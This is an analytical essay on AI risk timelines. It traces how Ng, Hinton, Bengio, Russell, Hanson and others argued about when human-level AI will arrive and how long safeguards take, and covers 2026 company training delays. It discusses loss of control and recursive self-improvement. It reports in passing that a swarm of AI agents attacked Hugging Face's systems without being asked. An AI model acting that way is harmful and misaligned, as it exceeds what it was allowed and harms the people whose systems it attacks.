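The best-known version of the answer came from Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google before joining the Chinese search company Baidu. In *The case against killer robots*, an early 2015 interview in Splinter, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Hundreds of years from now, he said, pollution might be killing people in a crowded Martian colony and somebody would have to deal with it, but nobody can do anything productive about it today. AI that turned evil might also be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he didn't know how to work on something so distant.

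Ng kept using the comparison. At a conference in March 2016, according to Fortune (2016), he added that he had no objection to committees on the subject but didn't want to sit on one. *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) quotes a version that ends "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out".

Ng's comparison of AI risk to overpopulation on Mars implies that the danger is far away and that we would see it coming. Colonists on Mars would watch their towns fill up over decades, so they could safely leave the problem until then. Bostrom replied to people like Ng that a distant danger can still arrive without warning. Hinton and Bengio later replied that the danger wasn't far away. Either reply gives people a reason to start work now.

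Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, argued that AI still needed breakthroughs but that these can happen overnight, so nobody could justify Ng's confidence about the centuries ahead. This argument required neither a near date nor a fast takeoff. Russell made it through a story in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Raffi Khatchadourian's profile of Bostrom. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark in the papers the next day, went for a walk in irritation, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

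Other researchers in the profile also focused on when AI would arrive. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford thought it ridiculous to discuss such things when AI was "eons away". Oren Etzioni conceded that the field would one day have to face Bostrom's questions, and said much of the disagreement was about time scale. Some of their colleagues also had a different objection. When a group of AI researchers met at Asilomar in California some years earlier to consider the long-term risks, most were sceptical about the intelligence explosion itself, which seemed to assume answers to many open questions. They also thought AI was far off, but learning that human-level AI was close would not necessarily have resolved their doubts about an intelligence explosion.

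Ng had technical grounds for his long timeline. Translation programs of the time had read far more English and Chinese than any person could in a lifetime, yet they translated worse than people who had read a fraction as much. He inferred that people learn by a very different method and that human-level AI would require new algorithms. Eight years later, Hinton noted how much the language model GPT-4 knew despite having fewer connections than a brain, and suggested that it might have a "much better learning algorithm" than people do (Fortune, 2023). Anyone who came to share Hinton's view could no longer cite inefficient machine learning as a reason to expect a long wait.

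### Hinton's doubts in 2015

Khatchadourian came upon Hinton talking to Bostrom at a Royal Society conference in London in 2015. Hinton, then at Google, said he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and put himself in "the camp that is hopeless". When Bostrom asked what he meant, Hinton said that political systems would use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was too sweet.

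Hinton's hopelessness in that exchange was about governments, but he was hardly more optimistic about the technology itself. When Khatchadourian asked him afterwards whether people could control an AI, Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control its parents. He said that a baby has some control over its mother, because biology has wired her to respond, but that less intelligent things generally have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.

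Eight years before his public warnings, Hinton already had the doubts about control that would become central to them, but he put the arrival date at least 55 years away. He gave no opinion on how quickly superintelligence would follow, and his doubts did not require one, because he was comparing levels of intelligence.

Hinton left Google at the start of May 2023 (Metz, 2023, *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*, New York Times). He told the New York Times that a few people had believed AI could become smarter than humans, but that most, including him, had thought this was a long way off. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* quotes him as saying that he had expected it to take "30 to 50 years or even longer" and no longer did. The 2015 profile supports his recollection, since 2070 was 47 years away in 2023.

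Hinton was vaguer about his new date. The day after the Times article appeared, he told the BBC that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people as far as he could tell, "But I think they soon may be", as Fortune (2023) reported. He had reached this view by extending a trend, which is close to the opposite of predicting a discontinuity. In the Times interview, his advice was to take the recent difference in what AI could do and "propagate it forwards".

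Hinton had also changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. Sara Brown, writing for the MIT Sloan School of Management, reported that this was part of why he left Google, along with his age. His new view of digital intelligence and his new date support each other, since a machine that learns better than a brain will probably overtake it sooner. But someone could think digital minds superior in principle and still expect engineers to need another century to build a good one.

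It is also unclear how much Hinton's earlier calm depended on his belief that AI was far off. The reason he gave Bostrom for carrying on with his work was that discovery was sweet, not that the danger was remote. His expected date later moved by decades while his doubts about control stayed the same, so the new date is the most likely cause of his alarm. But this doesn't show that he would have stopped work in 2015 if he had thought AI was ten years away.

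### Bengio's change of mind

Bengio gave a fuller account of his own case in an essay he published on his website in August 2023, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. The essay discusses why AI researchers disagree so strongly about catastrophic risk. For most of his career, he recalls, he thought human-level AI was plausible but "decades to centuries away" (Bengio, 2023). The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He expected AI to bring society many benefits long before it posed any danger.

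He also had an argument that resembles Ng's. Because human-level AI seemed so far away, he and his colleagues imagined that it would work quite differently from the methods of the day, and nobody can easily design safety mechanisms for a machine without knowing how it will work. A distant date therefore made safety work nearly impossible as well as premature. But if human-level AI is ten years away, it will probably descend from existing systems, which researchers can study.

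A 2018 interview partly confirms Bengio's memory. In *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford 2018), he refused to give a best guess at when human-level AI would arrive. He said guessing was useless "because we have no clue", except that it would not arrive in the next few years. Borrowing a metaphor from Yann LeCun, another founder of deep learning, he compared researchers to people climbing a hill who see more hills behind it as they near the top and can't tell how many there are. The interview supports the claim that he thought human-level AI was not close, but the phrase "decades to centuries" comes from 2023. If he really had no clue when it would arrive, he also had no grounds for treating it as remote, as he says he did.

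Bengio read Russell's book *Human Compatible* before its publication in 2019. Russell argues in it that people could lose control of superhuman AI systems whose goals differ from theirs. Bengio writes in the essay that he understood the argument intellectually but went on believing that AI research was on a good course. He thought existential concerns deserved attention but would become relevant "only in a distant future". He was glad that other people worked on safety, and kept working on his own project of giving neural networks the ability to reason deliberately.

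When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures, and he found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed by its command of language, which he hadn't expected, and by its ability in most cases to at least appear to reason. GPT-4 reasoned noticeably better, although he thought its makers had probably changed nothing fundamental and had only used more computing power, longer training and more or better data. He had meanwhile spent over two years on a method of his own that might close the remaining gap. Together these led him to revise his estimate for human-level AI to "5 to 20 years with 90% confidence", or between 2028 and 2043.

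An interval like this is a strong claim for someone who had declined to guess five years earlier. The metaphor of the hills also gives reason to doubt it, since a researcher who has just climbed one hill cannot easily see the next. But progress had been faster than Bengio expected before. He told Ford that in 2013 he would not have believed that a computer could write captions for photographs within a year, and in 2014 his own group's system did it.

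Other beliefs changed along with the date. Bengio realised that language models had absorbed much about people and society that criminals or hostile governments might exploit, and that someone could turn a harmless model into a dangerous one at almost no cost. He began to read more about AI safety, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He had already known Russell's argument for four years, so the change was mainly in how seriously he took it, and it came after he had revised the date. TIME gives a similar chronology, in which he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust to how quickly AI could surpass people.

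Bengio himself gives a reason to doubt this account. He thinks researchers, himself included, like to see their work as good and take comfort in reassuring arguments. The distant date may therefore have been an excuse, and he may have had other motives for not worrying. But if it was only an excuse, he could have replaced it when it failed with one of the many that LeCun and others offered. Instead, he changed his views within months of changing his estimate, which suggests that the date had been a real reason for them.

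### Premise, excuse or deadline

A short timeline can play three roles in an argument for AI risk. It can be a premise that the conclusion depends on. It can take away a person's reason for ignoring an argument whose steps they already accept. Or it can make the conclusion urgent by leaving less time to act on it.

Suppose someone alarmed about AI learns for certain that human-level AI will not exist before 2200. If their argument for danger depended on AI arriving soon, they must give up the claim that AI is dangerous. But if the early date had only removed an excuse for ignoring the danger or set a deadline for addressing it, they can still believe that AI will endanger whoever is alive in 2200, and turn to other work in the meantime.

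Hinton would still believe in the danger if he expected AI to arrive much later. His argument that the less intelligent rarely control the more intelligent applies equally to 2030 and 2200, and he held it when he expected AI in 2070. In February 2026 he gave evidence to a committee of the Canadian Senate, and the Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026) records his argument in its simplest form. He said that an existential threat will arise when people create digital beings more intelligent than themselves, because nobody knows whether people can stay in control of them, and companies pursuing short-term profit will not make safety their first priority. He included no date or takeoff speed in this argument, and he described the threat as a longer-term one. He brought up timing only when he discussed what should happen next, saying that research on preventing such beings from wanting control was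 urgent because they were "no longer science fiction".

On 16 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a private briefing at the Capitol, to which he had invited members of both parties. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra as speakers. Asked how long lawmakers had to act, Hinton said, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year", according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), which relays a report by NBC News. The NDTV Profit article places the remark in the briefing, while HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026) says he made it to reporters afterwards and notes that the meeting produced no official record. In both accounts he was estimating how long Congress had left to establish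 safeguards, not when human-level AI would arrive, though people could easily repeat the figure as a prediction of its arrival.

For Bengio, shorter timelines mainly removed an excuse for setting aside the argument about control. He understood the argument in 2019 but set it aside because the danger seemed far off, and he took it up again when it no longer did. He also uses the date as a premise for some of his conclusions. One is that catastrophic outcomes were possible "within a few years", which is itself a claim about timing. Another is that people were racing to build systems they did not know how to control. This also depends on timing, because if there were no limit on the time available, researchers might learn how to control the systems before anyone builds them.

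Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists how soon superhuman AI could arrive first among the main reasons for taking the risk seriously. Many experts agree, he writes, that superhuman capabilities could arise in just a few years, though he adds that it could also take decades. He also argues that even a small probability of catastrophe deserves attention when the harm could be so large. His argument therefore requires only that such AI *might* arrive soon, and a person can act on that possibility without expecting it. He illustrates this attitude with Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi in 1939. Fermi thought there was a 10 per cent possibility of a chain reaction and considered it conservative to play this down, while Szilard considered it conservative to assume that it would happen and take precautions.

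Carlsmith's formula, risk = *p* × *q*, shows how someone can become alarmed without learning anything new about the danger. Here *p* is the probability of human-level AI by 2043, and *q* is the probability of catastrophe if it arrives. Hinton's 2015 remark, read literally, makes *p* zero, so he could have been certain that human-level AI would be catastrophic and still have seen no risk by 2043. Bengio's 2023 range makes *p* at least 90 per cent. If his earlier estimate of *p* was 10 per cent and *q* stayed at 10 per cent (both figures are invented), the risk by 2043 rose from 1 per cent to at least 9 per cent.

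A short timeline would have answered only one of Ng's objections. In 2015 he said he wasn't working on the problem because it was so far off, but he also said he saw no realistic path from the software of the day to software that turned evil. In terms of the formula, he thought both *p* and *q* were low, and a new date would have corrected only *p*.

### Whether they replaced anything

Hinton and Bengio both moved from a distant arrival date to a near one, and kept or strengthened a belief about control that had never depended on takeoff speed. They did not give up fast takeoff as a premise in the process. Nothing Hinton said at the Royal Society implies that he had once relied on it. He talked to the most prominent advocate of the classical argument, agreed with him that control would be difficult, and based his agreement on a comparison with children and parents. Bengio's account of his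 thinking before 2023 doesn't mention takeoff speed either. He took an argument about goals from Russell's book.

In the public debate, the main premise of the argument for AI risk did change, because different people were making the argument. In 2014 the most prominent person warning of AI catastrophe was Bostrom, who argued from the speed of takeoff. In 2023 the most prominent were the deep learning researchers Hinton and Bengio, who argued mainly from how soon advanced AI might arrive.

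Even so, the newcomers did not reject fast takeoff. Bengio left its speed open but kept two of the reasons it might be fast. His essay names "what capabilities to expect" as a factor alongside the date. Following Hinton, he argues that human-level AI will lead "automatically" to superhuman AI because of the advantages of digital hardware, such as the speed at which computers can share what they have learned. This is a claim about takeoff, but he doesn't say how long the change would take, and the argument doesn't rely on AI systems designing better ones. Bengio raised that second reason, Good's feedback loop, in interviews with the journalist behind the newsletter Obsolete, who reports his view that genuinely human-level systems could improve their own capabilities and so become, in effect, a new and more intelligent species.

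Christiano, the leading gradualist, has also become alarmed. In September 2026 he said that he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" and was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to help reduce it, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Unlike Bengio, he was working on the problem long before he thought it imminent, so he had never treated a distant date as a reason to put it off. For him the near date matters because it leaves less time to reduce the risk. He may also have changed his mind about speed, but his warning doesn't require that, since people could lose control at the end of a gradual process that began some time ago.

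Hinton's most recent statements are a different matter, because the event he dates has changed.

| Speaker and year | Event | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2015 | AI "achieved" | At least 55 years |
| Hinton, 2023, on his earlier view | AI smarter than people | 30 to 50 years or longer |
| Bengio, 2023, on his earlier view | Human-level AI | Decades to centuries |
| Bengio, 2023 | Human-level AI | 5 to 20 years |
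| Hinton, 2026, on what many researchers say | Superintelligence | A few years |

Bengio's estimate of 5 to 20 years is for human-level AI, so it leaves the length of the takeoff open. A forecast for superintelligence limits that length because it covers both the time until human-level AI and the takeoff that follows. If superintelligence is three years away and human-level AI doesn't exist yet, both periods have to fit into those three years, which makes the takeoff at least as fast as "moderate" on Bostrom's scale. Anyone who accepts such a forecast therefore accepts both a short timeline and a fairly fast takeoff, even if they never use the word "takeoff".

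In September 2026 Hinton also gave a reason to expect a fast takeoff. NDTV Profit quotes him as telling reporters that AI had reached the point of "designing better AI", that this was recursive self-improvement, and that it would get out of control unless people slowed down. I. J. Good had described this process in 1965, and Hinton was now saying it was already under way. He did not say how much of the design work AI was doing or how fast the process was moving, so we can't tell from his remark how long a takeoff would last.

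## The preparation-time argument, premise by premise

The early arrival of human-level AI is bad news only if people need more time to prepare than they will have. The argument that Hinton, Bengio and their colleagues based on their new dates therefore compares how long human-level AI will take to arrive with how long people need to get ready for it. Stuart Russell had already made this comparison in 2019, although he expected human-level AI to take most of a century.

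### Russell's asteroid

Russell's article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* draws on a chapter of *Human Compatible* and takes up Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replies that a distant problem can need attention now, because the right time to start depends on how long the solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. As a formula:

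latest safe start = arrival date − time the solution takes

If deflecting the asteroid takes ten years, work can wait until 2059, but if it takes forty, work has to begin by 2029. Nobody can say beforehand how long it will take, so people would begin at once.

Russell also thinks Ng's comparison is misleading, because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while researchers are already putting huge resources into making AI more capable. A closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

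The argument doesn't require superintelligent AI to be near. In *Russell's Human Compatible*, his review of Russell's book, Hanson quotes Russell's estimate that it was about eighty years away. Russell was fairly confident of "some breathing space" because he thought several major breakthroughs were still missing. But eighty years is too little if the solution takes a hundred. Russell wanted AI researchers to give up their standard method, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective, and to build machines that work out what people want. Hanson thinks Russell wanted to start eighty years early because he was asking for such a large change.

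### The argument in four premises

Bengio, Hinton and 23 co-authors, including Russell, apply similar reasoning to a much nearer date in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; final version in *Science*, May 2024). They ask readers to take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform humans in many critical domains "within the current decade or the next". Each year, spending on training the best models was tripling, while chips became 1.4 times as cost-effective and training methods 2.5 times as efficient. Together, these rates meant that the effective computing power behind the best models was growing about tenfold a year. Only an estimated 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety. Bengio and colleagues note that people took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and that for AI "decades could be too long".

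Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024) answers people who think human-level AI is possible but many decades away. He writes that progress might continue at the same rate or stall for decades. Nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, and laws, regulators and treaties take "many years, if not decades" to set up.

Put together, the argument has four premises:

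1. Human-level AI may arrive within years or decades.
2. Technical and political safeguards will take longer than that.
3. People cannot put the work off and then do it quickly.
4. Developers will not wait for the safeguards.

The conclusion is that human-level AI arrives before people are ready for it.

The first two premises together are that the safeguards will take longer than the time left until human-level AI, even if work on them begins now. The third is that people cannot shorten that work, and the fourth is that they will not delay human-level AI. Whether a timeline is short depends on how long the safeguards take. A thirty-year timeline is too short if they take fifty years, but a five-year timeline is long enough if they take two.

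Bengio divides the work in *D* into two problems. The control problem is how to build AI that behaves as its developers intend. The coordination problem is how to get companies and governments to act together so that nobody builds uncontrolled AI or uses controlled AI to dominate everybody else. He observes that with perfect coordination, people wouldn't absolutely need to solve the control problem, because they could all refrain from risky experiments. In the formula, coordination would let them extend *T* for as long as the technical work required.

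### When human-level AI might arrive

"Years or decades" covers most published forecasts. Sarma and colleagues compared several kinds in early 2026.

| Forecast | What arrives | When |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that outperform humans at every task | Median 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey |
| Same survey | Full automation of labour | Median 2116, 48 years earlier than in the 2022 survey |
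| Metaculus, a forecasting website | "Weak" and "strong" general AI, defined by lists of capabilities | About five years from 2025, down from 50 |
| Prediction markets, and models based on trends in computing power | General AI | Central estimates in the 2030s |
| Some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies | General AI | One to four years |

These forecasts are about different events. Full automation of labour requires firms to adopt the technology after it is invented, so the 2116 date gives little reassurance about what AI could do inside a laboratory before then. Outperforming humans at *every* task is also a stricter condition than doing nearly all intellectual work about as well as a skilled human, so 2047 is probably too late a date for the latter. The Metaculus forecasts may be too early, because a system could meet a list of criteria and still be unable to do many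 jobs.

The forecast dates are also unstable. The researchers' median moved by 13 years between surveys held a year apart, and Sarma and colleagues report that changing how a question is framed can move the answer by ten to fifteen years. Nobody has a track record of predicting human-level AI. The forecasts therefore support Bengio's claim that it *may* arrive soon much more strongly than the claim that it will.

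Hanson dismissed such surveys in a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. Researchers typically answered 40 or 50 years, but when a survey asked when most people would lose their jobs, the answers were about twice as long. He thought nobody should rely on the surveys because of this inconsistency, and he put human-level AI at least a century away. He preferred to trust people with long experience of many kinds of AI problem, and said he would be very surprised to meet one who thought the field was close to human-level AI. That part of his case is weaker now, since Hinton and Bengio have as much experience as anyone.

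Sarma and colleagues warn that if human-level AI is only one to four years away, much of the preparation they recommend may come too late. They call this "an argument for urgency". But if *T* is two years and *D* is ten, starting today instead of next year does not make people ready in time. To be ready, people would have to lengthen *T* by slowing AI development. As forecasts get shorter, the argument therefore shifts from being mainly a case for early research to being a case for delaying AI.

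### How long safeguards take

The European Union's AI Act shows how long laws can take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release. Enforcement for general-purpose models, the kind that ChatGPT runs on, began in August 2026, five years and four months after the proposal. Legislators have postponed the duties on high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, to December 2027 and August 2028. The last of these duties will take effect more than seven years after the proposal, in 2028, which Bengio gave in 2023 as the early end of his range for human-level AI.

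The Act is only one example. It covers much more than the most advanced models, and many governments had to agree on it, so a narrow law in a single country might take less time. A treaty would probably take longer. Bengio thinks a treaty on AI needs a shared interest in preventing disaster and a way to verify that everyone complies, and that verification is especially hard because software is easy to modify and hide.

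Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also thinks governments are too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree.

Bengio and colleagues suggest that governments could save time by passing laws in advance. These laws would take effect automatically once AI reached certain capabilities, and their requirements would relax if progress turned out to be slow. People who disagree about timelines could support such a law, because it would impose little burden if the capabilities never appeared. Legislators would still have to pass it, but they could start without waiting for proof of danger.

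Some safeguards have taken much less time. In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators the kind of access Anthropic's employees have. In October the company agreed to an independent assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and METR published findings in November, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. The process took about two months, but it depended on the company's consent. A law takes years partly because it also has to bind companies that object.

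The technical part of *D* is much harder to estimate. Engineers can estimate how long a bridge will take because they have built others, but nobody has built a superintelligence and kept it under control. Informed opinions differ enormously. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it well. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that getting the risk very low would take "many years of slowdown". Eli Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, the group that published *AI 2027*, says that this estimate already allows for companies' plans to use AI to speed up safety research.

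These two estimates may be compatible, because they are for different goals. An extra year could cut the risk from 20 per cent to 10 (invented figures), which would be a great reduction but would still leave the risk far from very low. Whether *D* is greater than *T* therefore depends on how safe people want to be. Bengio and colleagues are more cautious, and say they do not know whether technical work can solve the basic problems in time.

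### Hanson's case for waiting

Even if *D* is long today, it might be shorter for people who start later with more money and better information. Hanson has argued this for years. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a post by the computer engineer Wei Dai, quotes Hanson's 2017 complaint that AI risk had "become something of an industry" although foom was still the main reason for society to worry about it. Hanson accepted that foom would justify early work, because people would have to act before it happened, without knowing when it would. But he thought foom was unlikely, and he saw good reasons to wait without it.

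One reason is that people will know more later. Hanson told AI Impacts that useful work on preventing failures usually starts from a concrete design. He thought people in the year 1000 would have achieved very little if asked to prepare for nuclear war, social media addiction or invasions of privacy by the police. His review gives a similar answer to Russell's asteroid analogy. Astronomers who see an asteroid know what will happen and when, he writes, whereas Russell is warning that some sort of "thing" will "interact" with us in some way. Hanson compares this warning to hearing about the abstract possibility of nuclear weapons in 1500.

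The other main reason is that money invested now will pay for more research later. In his exchange with Dai, Hanson said that solving problems depends mostly on total resources, not time. At a real return of 5 per cent a year, a fund would be 11 times as large after fifty years.

He also expects the usual methods of control to keep working. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he imagines a taxi firm whose AI scheduler stops sending cars to the right places. The firm would quickly notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole company or army could do more damage if it stopped obeying its owners, but people already deal with disloyal managers and generals. Competitors and liability insurance also limit the harm to everyone else. Hanson wrote that no AI system then seemed "remotely inclined to mount a coup". Four years later, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the computer systems of the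 company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to.

Much of Hanson's case depends on what he calls *lumpiness*, the extent to which progress comes in a few large jumps instead of many small steps. His example is a technology expected to arrive in two centuries. If it depends on a single breakthrough that is equally likely in any year, the chance is 1 in 200 per year, or about 2.5 per cent over the next five years, which is enough to justify some precautions. If it depends on thousands of small advances, it might take 10 per cent more or less than two hundred years, and the chance of seeing it within five years is practically zero. He thinks most innovation comes from many small advances. For example, the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800, and the biggest jumps made up a small fraction of the total improvement.

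However, smooth progress is reassuring only if advanced AI is still far off. If it is five years away, steady progress makes its arrival in five years more certain. A shorter wait also reduces the benefit of saving, since after five years at the same rate of return the fund has grown by only 28 per cent.

Hanson accepted this in principle. He told AI Impacts that it is crazy to build a research field long before anyone needs it, but that starting could make sense if building the field would take roughly as long as the time left until it was needed. His advice to wait therefore depends on his beliefs that there will be no foom and that human-level AI is a century or more away. Someone who rejects the second belief has a reason to start now even if Hanson is right about foom. Advocates trying to persuade outsiders to act early can therefore cite a short timeline instead of the fast takeoff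 used in the classical argument.

### What people cannot buy late

Dai made this point in reply to Hanson. He wrote that one reason for urgency besides foom was the judgement that people had already passed the warning signs at which the work becomes worthwhile. Hanson answered that human-level AI "isn't remotely close", and that people in every research field want more money for their field, so outsiders should not simply believe them. Dai replied that Hanson did not seem to believe in foom either, yet had debated it at length without even mentioning the possibility that human-level AI was close enough to justify substantial work. Hanson then asked him for a good argument that it was that close.

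The evidence for short timelines was thin when Dai and Hanson had this exchange in 2019. Dai conceded that he knew of no really good argument that human-level AI would arrive within a few decades. He cited Christiano, who had given a 15 per cent chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years and a 35 per cent chance within twenty. Hanson called these "crazy extreme predictions" and offered to bet against them. He may still win the ten-year part of the bet, which would end in 2029. But the forecasts that Sarma and colleagues collected have moved much closer to Christiano's view than to Hanson's.

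Dai also argued that waiting does not help if the scarce resource is people. A donor can invest money and spend it later, but a researcher who does something else this year does not add to the number of researchers available in ten years. Money was not the main constraint on safety research even then, and Dai expected much more of it once the danger was obvious. A donor who saved until then would be adding to a large pool of money that was hard to turn into qualified researchers.

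Several commenters doubted that more researchers could make up for less time. One compared safety research to the discovery of general relativity, which fifty mediocre physicists could not have made in Einstein's place, and which fifty Einsteins would not have made fifty times as fast. Another guessed that in software development

output = time × log(number of programmers)

Suppose ten programmers need ten years to finish a project. If only total effort matters, as Hanson suggested, a hundred programmers could finish it in one year. Under the commenter's formula, finishing in one year would take ten billion programmers, more than the world's population. The formula is only a guess, but it illustrates how much the number of programmers needed depends on whether the work has to be done in sequence.

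A third commenter pointed out that if safety needs a single breakthrough that a small team could make, as with public key encryption, then many teams can search for it independently. If each team has a 5 per cent chance of success in a year, a hundred teams working for one year are as likely to succeed as ten teams working for ten. In that case, Hanson is right that people can do the work late, as long as the teams do not all make the same mistakes.

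Events in 2026 provide some evidence for both sides. Amodei said that delaying the training of a model let Anthropic move staff into security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. A company can do this kind of work quickly by assigning more people to it. But finding software flaws is a familiar task with clear signs of success, so Anthropic's progress doesn't show that researchers could solve the control problem in the same way. AI systems that do research might also ease the talent shortage that worried Dai, but Bengio and colleagues think the safety problems are unlikely to resolve themselves as AI improves.

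Amodei's reason for wanting a delay now also supports part of Hanson's case. He thinks pausing in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not deceive people or act coherently in the world. Studying them to understand the dangers of advanced AI would, in his view, have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, a year of safety research is worth more when it comes late, as Hanson said. That is a reason to make the late period longer, but not to ignore the problem until then.

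Dai gives another reason not to leave the work until after human-level AI arrives. Safe systems are likely to cost more to design and run, so if companies deploy human-level systems with the wrong goals first, safe ones may never catch up commercially. AI could also take over the economy at a pace that is slow for AI but too fast for people to find a solution.

### Will developers wait?

In 2023 an open letter asked all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio signed it, but Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not. Bengio and colleagues point out that until research makes AI reliably safe, even a company that takes the danger seriously may fall behind its competitors if it waits.

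By September 2026 some of those companies were asking for more time themselves. OpenAI had paused training on its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group of users, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Amodei published his essay on 12 September, he said, because AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what misaligned agents might do. He proposed embedded evaluators in every leading company, then common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and finally an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the embedded evaluators. Altman promised to match that commitment, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct.

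Governments were less willing. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Their reluctance matters because Amodei says some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

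Anthropic has since gone further on its own. On 30 November, Amodei announced in a second essay that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. Amodei recommended waiting 60 to 90 days, but the company has not yet adopted a wait that long.

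| Company | What it delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training of GPT-6 Astra | A little more than two weeks |
| Anthropic | Release of Mythos | February to June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days |

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, mentions the Mythos delay and cites an October post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead because of it. But holding back a release does not by itself postpone human-level AI, because the company still has the model and can build on it. The newsletter's author also observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original pretraining date, so outsiders cannot check that it moved. Anthropic did disclose a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market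 listing, where a false statement would have legal consequences. But it also released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

These delays disprove the fourth premise in its absolute form, since developers do sometimes wait, but they fall far short of what the same people say is necessary. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the first essay, he thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50. After the second, he changed this estimate to 85.

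Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Anthropic's models separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from a critical level of capability. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between a year and a year and a half, which is about the lower end of Amodei's "extra year or two". Even these totals overstate the delay, because the company can continue its research with older models during each wait.

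Progress has also sped up in the meantime. According to The Straits Times, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. At that rate, progress that used to take a year takes a little over six months, and a six-week delay restores only about a quarter of the difference.

Whether developers could wait longer depends partly on how much time they need. Lifland argues that the United States is not many years ahead of China, so American companies could not slow down long enough without losing their lead. He therefore wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiation fails and China is determined to race, he favors resuming development as slowly as possible without letting China overtake. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't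 want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. If a year or two is enough, companies and governments in democratic countries might be able to arrange the delay themselves, but they would need China's cooperation if Lifland is right about how long the technical work takes.

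## Time before arrival compared with time after it

Amodei and Hanson both expect safety work to achieve more when researchers can study advanced systems than when they have to imagine them. If so, whether people will be ready depends on both the number of years left and how many of them come after human-level AI arrives.

### A model with two rates of work

Suppose that making advanced AI safe takes *R* units of work. Researchers complete *p* units a year during the *A* years before human-level AI exists. They complete *q* units a year during the *D* years from then until nobody can correct AI systems any longer. (Some of these letters have new meanings: *p* and *q* are now rates of work instead of probabilities, and *D* is the time after arrival instead of the time safeguards take.) People are ready in time if

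*p* × *A* + *q* × *D* ≥ *R*

Let *R* be 100 and *p* be 3. Like the other numbers in the model, these are illustrative, not measured. A late arrival is 30 years away and an early one is 5. A slow takeoff leaves 5 years for corrections, and a fast one leaves a tenth of a year, or about five weeks.

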